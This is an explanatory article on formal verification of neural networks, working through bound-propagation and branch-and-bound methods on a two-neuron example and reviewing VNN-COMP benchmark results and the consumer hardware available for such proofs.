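# Formal verification of neural networks on ordinary hardware: what is feasible and what benchmarks show

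## What it means to prove a property of a neural network

Formal verification of neural networks means mathematically proving statements about what a trained network can output. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs. A verifier takes a network and a constraint, and tries to prove that the network satisfies the constraint for every input in a stated set, such as every sensor reading an aircraft could get while another aircraft approaches head-on. Early tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, which researchers still use as a benchmark.

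Proofs are useful because engineers train a neural network on finitely many examples and expect it to behave well on inputs outside those examples. It often does, but Katz and colleagues point to known cases in which a slight change to an input produces a wrong and unexpected output. Such errors are hard to accept in software that steers a vehicle or an aircraft.

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If v is the list of values in one layer, the next layer holds ReLU(Wv + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Training searches for good values of W and b. These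 values don't change after training, so the network is then a fixed function f from inputs to outputs. Whether f ever exceeds 2 on some set of inputs is therefore a mathematical question with a yes or no answer.

### A network small enough for paper

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses these weights in an illustration without the ReLU steps. Finding the largest possible y means considering four cases, because each of the two neurons either passes its sum on or outputs zero.

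| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y | Limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2·x1 | at most 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | at most 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | at most 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, hence y = 2, and the true maximum is exactly 2. (Any other x2 does as well when x1 = 1, because then h1 = 1 + x2 and h2 = 1 − x2.)

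That table is a formal proof about infinitely many inputs. It needs only four rows because the network has only two ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues note that n ReLU neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. Nobody can list them all for 300 neurons, so verifiers have to avoid examining most of them.

### Properties and counterexamples

A property is a constraint on a network's outputs that must hold for every input in a stated set. Many papers use the word specification for the same thing. With X for the set of allowed inputs and ψ for the constraint, Vorobyov and Ilyushin write the claim as:

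for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

For the small network X is the square of all pairs between −1 and 1, and ψ could be "y ≤ 2", which makes the property true. In practice verifiers work on the dual problem, a search for an input that breaks the constraint:

is there an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false?

Such an x is a counterexample, and the property holds exactly when none exists. If the constraint is y ≤ 1.9 instead, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample, which is enough to disprove the property.

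The file formats follow the second form. A user supplies the network in the ONNX format and specifies the property in a language named VNN-LIB by describing a counterexample. To prove y ≤ 2, the user asks for x1 and x2 in the allowed range with y > 2. An answer of "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain that users must negate the property themselves, and that a property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in the file. A user who makes a mistake in this translation could end up with a valid proof of the wrong statement.

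The verified network can also differ from the deployed one. The proof applies to the network as translated into ONNX, and solvers often treat its values as exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) tries to expose this numerical mismatch by requiring the user to declare number types.

### Why many tests do not add up to a proof

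A test covers one input. The claim that y ≤ 1.999 for the small network is false, since y reaches 2, but the inputs that violate it fill only about one four-thousandth of the square. A thousand random tests will therefore all pass about 78 percent of the time. For the claim y ≤ 1.999999, the strip of violating inputs is a thousand times thinner, and no finite number of tests can rule out an even thinner strip.

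The largest value found by testing is only a lower bound on the true maximum. More tests can raise it to 1.99 or 1.9999, but proving the property requires an upper bound, which has to come from an argument about all the inputs at once.

A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but there are far too many to test them all. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, a change that hardly anyone would see, there are up to 3^3,072 possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

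Adversarial attacks search for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output towards a violation. They do much better than random sampling and find many counterexamples quickly, and most verifiers run one before attempting a proof. A failed attack doesn't prove the property, because the attack may have missed a counterexample. To catch faulty verifiers, researchers can build networks with counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss.

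### What a verifier can report

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run the entries on a common pool of tasks, using cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists thirteen tools and 3,618 tasks for the latest edition.

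The competition calls each task an instance, which consists of one network, one property and one time limit. In 2026 each instance built on the collision-avoidance networks had a limit of 116 seconds, although the original verification times for these properties ran from seconds to days. The same property with a limit of one hour is a different instance and may well have a different result.

For each instance, the verifier shows that the property holds (proved), finds a counterexample (refuted), or gives no answer in time (unsettled). An instance counts as solved if it is proved or refuted. VNN-COMP awards ten points for either result, so readers cannot tell from a score alone how many instances were proved.

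Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proofs usually can't be checked so quickly, so the user relies on the verifier being sound, which means that it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" for every instance is sound.

A verifier is complete if, with unlimited time and memory, it would settle every instance in its class, such as all networks with ReLU steps and linear constraints. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines completeness in much the same way and adds that a complete solver's counterexamples must be genuine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical claim from the team behind the verifier PyRAT, that for ReLU networks the tool will always reach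 a true or false result "given enough time". With a limit of two minutes, a complete verifier can still leave an instance unsettled.

Many sound methods are incomplete by design. They compute limits that the outputs cannot exceed, but these limits may be loose. For the small network, a method that can establish only y ≤ 4 proves y ≤ 5 but cannot determine whether y ≤ 2 holds, although both are true.

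### Around a point, over a region, over every state

All the properties below have the form "for all x in X". They differ in the choice of X, which affects how useful a proof is.

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance ε, the perturbation radius, of that input. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single brightness value, so ε = 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps out of 255. Cordeiro and colleagues give a variant for networks that output quantities instead of classes, which requires that the output move by at most δ when the input moves by at most ε.

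Each image defines a separate property. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, the proposer used six classifiers and 10,000 test images for each, giving 60,000 verification tasks. Even if all of them had ended in a proof, a new photograph would almost certainly fall outside the small regions those proofs covered.

Nobody can write a formula for the set of inputs one would ideally verify, such as all pictures of a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, a union of small regions around known examples. This is reasonable, but a proof of local robustness then does not show whether the network recognises pedestrians in general.

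Engineers can state the input region directly when the inputs have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take five numbers (a distance, angles and speeds) and score five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network gives the advisory with the lowest score. Under Property 3 of the benchmark, the network must not advise clear of conflict if the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft. X is a box with one interval for each of the five inputs, and a counterexample would be a point in that box where clear of conflict has the lowest score.

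The benchmark has ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 instances. The original study found a counterexample to one property, which concerns what the network may advise after a "weak left" when the vertical separation is large. The counterexample confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

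Some properties must hold over a controller's whole state space. A safety certificate is a function, here itself a neural network, that marks a set of a machine's states as safe. Every marked state must satisfy the safety constraint, and from every marked state the controlled machine must move to another marked state, so that it never leaves the set. A single state that violates either condition can invalidate the certificate, so a proof that covers only the areas around sample points is of little use. The cersyve benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include, requires both conditions to hold at every state within fixed bounds, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks incorporate the controller and the equations of motion, so a verifier can treat the whole as one function. The proof therefore applies to a real machine only as far as those equations describe it.

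Some useful properties relate two runs of a network, or two networks. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, get similar outputs. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express this directly. In the second version, Roy and colleagues added support for several networks and for several uses of one network.

### Statistical guarantees and cryptographic proofs

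A statistical guarantee shares some vocabulary with these proofs, but it only limits how often a network fails. If a thousand randomly drawn inputs all satisfy a property, one can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of inputs drawn in the same way violate it. For the small network and the claim y ≤ 1.999, that statement would be correct even though the claim is false. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately, because they aren't drawn in the same way.

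Statistical methods are most useful for networks too large for other methods, and some verifiers use them. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, offers one alongside its exact methods. Its developers say that the statistical method scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entry, samples the network and then optimises from the best samples. Its developer describes the resulting "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

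A cryptographic proof of computation covers a single run. A company that serves a network could attach such a proof to an answer, and the customer could check that the answer came from running the network the company had committed to on the customer's own input. In some schemes the customer can do this without seeing the weights. The answer may still be wrong, and a slightly different input might have produced a very different one. A verifier's proof covers every input in X, but it doesn't show that the company is running the verified network.

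### What remains to be asked

The time and hardware these proofs require determine who can use them. Can a person obtain such proofs for networks of practical size on ordinary hardware, meaning a laptop or desktop that a private person can buy, with at most one consumer graphics card? What do the published benchmark results show about this, given that most come from cloud machines and from networks that researchers chose for benchmarking? What evidence is still missing?

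## How verifiers find a proof and what makes them slow

Verifiers compute bounds that cover many combinations of ReLU states at once, instead of working through every combination separately as in the four-row table for the small network. They split an instance into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The running time depends mostly on how many cases they need.

The same small network can show how each method works. Its two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and it helps to name the sums that enter the ReLU steps:

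z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = h1 + h2

The true maximum of y is 2. Suppose a user wants a proof that y ≤ 2.5.

### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest value l and a highest value u for every neuron through the network. The highest value of a weighted sum combines the highest value of each input that has a positive weight with the lowest value of each input that has a negative weight. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write this with W⁺ for the positive weights and W⁻ for the negative ones:

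new l = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new u = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

For the small network, z1 is at most 1 + 1 = 2 and at least −2. Similarly, z2 = x1 − x2 is at most 1 − (−1) = 2 and at least −2. After the ReLU steps, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4.

That bound is correct but loose. Reaching y = 4 would require h1 = 2 and h2 = 2 at the same input, but h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 only when x2 = −1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately and ignores the inputs they share. However, it takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

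### Straight lines around a ReLU

CROWN, a method on which many current verifiers build, keeps that record by bounding every neuron with a linear function of the inputs. Weighted sums are linear already. For a ReLU whose input z may lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, CROWN uses one straight line that never rises above the ReLU and one that never falls below it:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1

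In the small network l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5z + 1. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only inputs remain:

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)

= 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2

= x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The two x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The resulting bound proves that y is at most 3, but not that it is at most 2.5. At the input (1, 0), for example, the upper lines allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, although both neurons equal 1 there.

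When computing an upper bound, CROWN uses the lower line for any neuron that enters the output with a negative weight. In a deeper network, CROWN needs l and u for each layer before it can draw that layer's lines, so it repeats the backward pass for the neurons of each layer. This requires much more computation than intervals do.

The slope λ of the lower line is a free choice, and α-CROWN tunes it separately for each neuron by gradient steps. With the same slope for both neurons, the lower bound on y is:

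y ≥ λ(x1 + x2) + λ(x1 − x2) = 2λ·x1 ≥ −2λ

A slope of 1 gives y ≥ −2, a slope of 0.5 gives y ≥ −1, and a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any point and the verifier remains sound.

Tuning doesn't lower the upper bound of 3, because that bound depends only on the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. Solving a linear program over all the lines doesn't lower it either, because the point with h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfies all of them.

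These bounds are enough for some properties. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal 2026 competition entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and reports "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. Its developer wanted to find out how many competition instances these methods could settle on their own, and it came ninth of thirteen.

### Splitting into cases

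A ReLU neuron is unstable if the computed bounds on its input z allow both negative and positive values over the input set. Only unstable neurons need the approximate lines. A stable neuron's output is either always z or always 0 over the input set, so the verifier can use that formula exactly.

Branch and bound makes unstable neurons stable by assuming the sign of their input z. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and considers two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, which together cover all inputs. It computes bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved, and splits the others again.

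| Case | Bound on y | Is y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | Not yet, split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Not yet, split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 ≤ 2 | Proved |

The proof takes three cases and even establishes y ≤ 2. That is only one fewer than the original four rows, because the case z1 ≤ 0 needed no further split. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, closing a case after a single split would remove the need to check 2^299 combinations. If a verifier finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports a counterexample.

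An assumption such as z1 ≥ 0 also restricts the inputs, and a good bound should use this. Consider the lower bound on y in the last case of the table. There y = 2·x1, which over the whole square can be as low as −2. This is worse than the bound of 0 that α-CROWN found before any splitting. The inputs in this case satisfy z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, though, so subtracting non-negative multiples of z1 and z2 still leaves a valid lower bound:

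y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2), for any β1, β2 ≥ 0

With β1 = β2 = 1 everything cancels and the bound is 0 again. β-CROWN works this way and tunes the β values and the slopes together by gradient steps. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, this avoids solving a linear program for every case. A graphics card can then bound thousands of cases at once as one large matrix multiplication, if they fit in its memory.

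α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, has won every VNN-COMP since 2021. Kaulen and colleagues remark that the best tools seem to be converging on branch and bound with linear bound propagation on a graphics card.

Verifiers can also split the input set, which makes even intervals useful. If a verifier cuts the square into strips in which x2 runs from a to a + w, then in each strip h1 is at most 1 + a + w and h2 is at most 1 − a, so y is at most 2 + w. Four strips of width 0.5 are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. No finite number of strips is enough to prove y ≤ 2, which the splits on neurons did prove.

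### Integer programs and cutting planes

A mixed-integer program expresses the same cases as equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. Each unstable neuron gets a variable p, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·p, h ≤ z − l(1 − p)

With p = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with p = 0 they force h = 0. The solver first lets p take any value between 0 and 1. For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper limits are then h ≤ 2p and h ≤ z + 2 − 2p, which add up to 2h ≤ z + 2. This is the same as CROWN's line h ≤ 0.5z + 1, so the solver also starts from y ≤ 3 and has to branch. The α,β-CROWN team uses this formulation only for smaller networks, after α-CROWN has tightened the bounds l and u.

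A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real state of the network satisfies but some of the impossible states do not. Two cuts are enough for the small network:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Both inequalities hold because x1 is at most 1 and the right-hand sides are never negative. Adding the inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without splitting. The impossible point at (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5 violates both.

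Useful inequalities of this kind, called cuts, are hard to find because a large network has a vast number of valid cuts and few of them help with a given property. α,β-CROWN includes two methods that use cuts. GCP-CROWN adds them to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives them from branch and bound. When a combination of neuron states is found to contain no counterexample, BICCOS converts that result into an inequality that tightens the bounds elsewhere.

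### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers work forwards and compute the set of values each layer can reach. A zonotope describes such a set as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the sums are exactly z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. For inputs between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies within 0.5 of the line 0.5z + 0.5, so each ReLU step adds one new noise term:

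h1 = 0.5(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

h2 = 0.5(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

y = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

So y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as CROWN's, but the lower limit is looser than the 0 that α-CROWN reaches. PyRAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, are built on zonotopes and add splitting. CORA also repeatedly narrows the input set to an enclosure of the part that could still be unsafe.

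A star set adds linear constraints on the noise terms, which allow an exact analysis. At each unstable neuron, the verifier splits the star in two and adds z ≥ 0 to one half and z ≤ 0 to the other. For the small network, this produces four stars, one for each row of the original table, and the maximum over each star is exact.

NNV tries a loose approximation first, then a tighter one, and the exact analysis last. The exact analysis can compute the complete set of counterexamples, which branch and bound doesn't normally do. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, switches between coarse zonotopes and precise stars depending on how hard the current subproblem is. The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, so the exact analysis has the same exponential worst case as branch and bound.

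### Learning from closed cases

Programs that solve logical formulas record combinations that have failed, a technique called conflict learning. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, applies it to neural networks. In the search for an input with y > 2.5, the verifier ruled out the case z1 ≤ 0. It can then record the rule "neuron 1 is on in every counterexample" and apply it wherever neuron 1 comes up again.

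With only two neurons, there is no work left to save. In a large search, the verifier may close a case after twenty decisions, only three of which mattered. A rule about those three then lets it skip every other part of the search where the same three states occur together. The NeuralSAT team says that its tool, unlike many of its competitors, needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

### NP-completeness and what follows from it

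Every complete method above can run into exponentially many cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone who knows which neurons are on in a counterexample can recover the input by solving one linear program, so checking is easy. But finding a counterexample is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. No known method solves every such list in time that grows only polynomially with its length, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

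A ReLU network can encode a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. Subtracting one such term per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to exclude those values. This output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the sum is zero only when every variable is 0 or 1. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is then a solution of the formula.

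The NP-completeness of verification doesn't by itself show that verifying practical networks is infeasible. The theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow. It doesn't show that practical networks resemble the hardest ones, and it sets no minimum time for any particular network. It also doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as CROWN, which finishes in polynomial time on every network but sometimes returns "unknown".

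The SAT ReLU benchmark comes close to a direct test. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and encoded each as a network. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. A network with v variables and c clauses has one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, hence at most 700. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for 2025:

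| Tool | Proved (of 50) | Refuted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 10 |

Three tools solved all 100 instances, whose networks encode Boolean satisfiability, the problem used to prove that verification is NP-complete. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, so the tools cannot have tried them one by one. NP-completeness alone therefore doesn't mean that a verifier will fail.

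The result shows little else, because dedicated logic solvers have long been able to solve random formulas with 100 variables easily, and many of the benchmark's formulas are smaller.

These tools would presumably fail on larger formulas too. PyRAT and nnenum, in the lower half of the table, are both complete for ReLU networks, yet each left 41 of the 50 true properties unproved. All the tools ran on the same instances, so the difference in results comes from how they search.

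### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved all 32 instances of a benchmark whose networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. Only α,β-CROWN solved all twelve instances of the cersyve benchmark, whose safety certificates have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

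Unstable neurons matter more, and their number depends on the property as well as the network. For example, at the input (0.6, 0.1), z1 = 0.7 and z2 = 0.5. If a local robustness property lets each input change by up to ε, each sum can change by up to 2ε. At ε = 0.2 both sums stay positive, so y = 2·x1 exactly and the verifier doesn't need to split. At ε = 0.3, z2 can fall to −0.1, so its neuron becomes unstable. At ε = 0.4 both neurons are unstable, so doubling the perturbation radius from 0.2 raises the number of possible cases from one to four.

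A larger radius also loosens the bounds, because it widens the range of z. CROWN's upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). The gap is 1 for a range from −2 to 2 and 0.25 for a range from −0.5 to 0.5.

The number of inputs has a similar effect. A weighted sum can change by up to ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values, so with more inputs the same ε usually produces wider ranges. The number of inputs also limits which methods are practical. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into four pieces gives 1,024 boxes, which is manageable. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3,072 boxes, so verifiers split on neurons there instead.

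Bounds can become looser with each layer. Suppose a network without ReLU steps repeatedly applies the small network's weights, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Every two applications double both inputs, so after 20 layers the true range is ±1,024. Interval bounds double at every layer, so they reach ±1,048,576.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's inner bounds with intervals on trained digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The lower bounds shifted by less than a millionth for the shallowest network, by 5.64 for one of medium depth and by 792 for the deepest. All of them remained sound, but a verifier can prove almost nothing with a bound that is off by 792.

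Finally, an upper bound takes more work to prove the closer it is to the true maximum. In the example above, proving y ≤ 2.5 takes four strips and proving y ≤ 2.01 takes 200.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Whoever trains the network can influence most of these causes. Ordinary training reduces the error on each example, whereas certified training computes bounds over a small region around each example and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. This favours weights for which quickly computed bounds are already tight, but it often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

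Several competition benchmarks contain such networks. The CORA team trained one architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, on three image datasets in three ways: ordinary training, training with intervals, and training with sets of inputs. The 2025 results pool the three training methods, so they don't show how much each one helped. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the proposers used CROWN during training and then removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove, so the scores exclude these easy proofs.

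Certified training is of no use to someone who receives a finished network and must verify it as it stands.

### Making the same function harder to verify

If difficulty depends on unstable neurons, adding some without changing the network's function should slow verifiers down. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built a tool named ReluSplitter that does exactly this. One of their examples is the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) with x1 between 1 and 4 and x2 between 1 and 2. Its input lies between 3 and 7, so it is stable. ReluSplitter replaces it with three neurons:

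a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3.5)

b = ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 3.5)

m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so a − b equals x1 + x2 − 3.5, and m equals the original neuron for every input. But the input of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. The example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, and 16 possible cases instead of 4.

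The rewritten network is also larger, and the extra size alone could slow a verifier. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version of each network with the same added neurons but without the added instability. They started from instances that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, tripled the time limit for the new versions, and took the median time over five runs. The machine had a consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, and a 64-core processor.

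The table gives the slowdown beyond that of the control version. A value of 1 means additional time equal to the original running time.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN, mean (median) | NeuralSAT, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 156 | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.72 (0.09) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 41 | 11.54 (0.02) | 5.28 (0.25) |
| Oval21, convolutional | 86 | 1.86 (0.79) | 8.72 (1.49) |
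| SRI ResNet | 67 | 3.17 (0.00) | 3.87 (0.68) |

The averages are high because a minority of instances became much slower, including one on the MNIST networks that took about 150 times as long. The medians are much lower, though not negligible everywhere. On Oval21, the median additional time was 79 percent of the original running time for α,β-CROWN and 149 percent for NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen attribute the gap between mean and median to very easy instances, where loading the software takes most of the time. Time limits also hide part of the slowdown. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 rewritten instances that had timed out, this time with a limit of 20 minutes, only 7 were solved.

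The control isn't perfect, since α,β-CROWN also slowed down considerably on some control versions of the SRI ResNet networks. Nguyen also co-develops NeuralSAT, one of the verifiers in the comparison. Still, the networks compute the same function before and after, so whether the property holds cannot explain the slowdown.

The 2025 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 171 instances (77.7 percent), proving 151 and refuting 20. PyRAT came second with 77 instances solved. These results show that small, familiar networks can still be hard for the leading verifier, but they don't isolate the effect of rewriting because the benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks.

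### Speedups from 2025 and 2026

Better algorithms keep reducing the number of cases. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the input set that cannot contain a counterexample and then tightens the bounds on the rest. The idea works well on the small network. CROWN's bound was y ≤ x1 + 2, so a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need x1 > 0.5, and the verifier can drop three quarters of the square. In the remaining quarter z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, which gives a tighter upper line:

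h ≤ 2(z + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.8z + 0.4

y ≤ 0.8(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting on any neuron. In the competition report, the tool's developers say the method can cut problem size and total running time by more than half for stability proofs of neural controllers.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier can reuse work across related instances. Finding the largest safe perturbation radius, for example, requires verifying the same network at many radii. If a combination of neuron states contains no counterexample at one radius, it contains none at any smaller radius, so the verifier can keep the rule that excludes it. The verifier must not apply that rule at a larger radius, where the same combination may contain a counterexample.

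They added this to the verifier Marabou and searched for the safe radius of each of 1,000 handwritten digits. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup. The number of digits with a settled radius rose from 160 to 185, leaving 815 unsettled.

The gain was larger for certificates of a spacecraft docking controller with four state variables, where Marabou repeatedly halved the input set. On the 491 queries that needed splitting, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. In a third task, finding the parts of a traffic sign image that determine its classification, reuse barely changed the average size of the result, from 848.5 to 844.2 features.

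These speedups apply to series of related queries, not to a single proof. They are also small compared with exponential growth. In the worst case, one more unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, which would cancel a speedup of 1.92.

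## What ordinary hardware can hold and compute

A slower personal computer takes longer to complete the same proof, but a verifier that runs out of memory usually stops without an answer. Graphics memory tends to run out first, because the leading tools compute their bounds on a graphics card, which typically has less memory than the rest of the computer.

### Typical personal computers in 2026

The games platform Steam runs a voluntary monthly survey of its users' hardware. Gamers probably own faster machines than most private buyers, so the survey likely overstates what ordinary hardware can do. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026), eight-core processors overtook six-core ones for the first time. The most common amount of graphics memory was 16 GB, with 25.9 percent of users, against 25.32 percent for 8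 GB. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) puts the share of eight-core processors at 27.85 percent and adds that a memory shortage is raising the prices of cards with more than 8 GB.

The FPS Review's *Trends from the March 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that 40.97 percent of surveyed systems had 16 GB of main memory and 36.62 percent had 32 GB. The site suspected a sampling anomaly because the 32 GB share had dropped sharply within a month. But 16 GB was still the standard amount in early May, according to Techlomedia's *Windows 11 dominates Steam in 2026* (2026).

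The figure for graphics memory is probably too high. HotHardware's *Steam gaming standard shifts* reports that the most popular card sold with 16 GB, the GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, has a share of only 2.4 percent, including its 8 GB version. The outlet guesses that many of the 16 GB entries are integrated graphics chips, which borrow main memory. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve, the company behind Steam, also had to fix an error that misreported the memory of some cards. The most common card in July was the RTX 3060, with a share of nearly 4 percent. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) attributes this partly to Nvidia's decision to sell the 12 GB version again.

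A typical machine therefore has six or eight cores, 16 or 32 GB of main memory and perhaps 8 to 12 GB of graphics memory. For more money, a private buyer can get 128 GB of main memory and a 24 GB card such as the RTX 4090, which Li and Nguyen used. Both machines count as ordinary hardware, but most PC owners could not reproduce a result that needs the more expensive one.

### The three competition machines

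For VNN-COMP 2025 each team chose one of three cloud machines. Kaulen and colleagues give these specifications:

| Machine | Virtual cores | Main memory | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

Amazon, which rents out these machines, counts each physical core as two virtual cores, one per thread. The V100 machine therefore has about 4 physical cores, the A10G machine 16, and the machine without a graphics card 32.

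A mid-range desktop with 64 GB of main memory and a 16 GB card matches the V100 machine in cores and memory. The V100's one advantage is that it handles 64-bit numbers at half its 32-bit speed, while consumer cards slow down far more. Only an expensive desktop matches the A10G machine. A typical personal computer has a third to a half of the A10G machine's graphics memory and an eighth to a quarter of its main memory. The processor-only machine is a workstation with at least four times the cores and eight times the memory of a typical computer, and few private buyers would pay for one.

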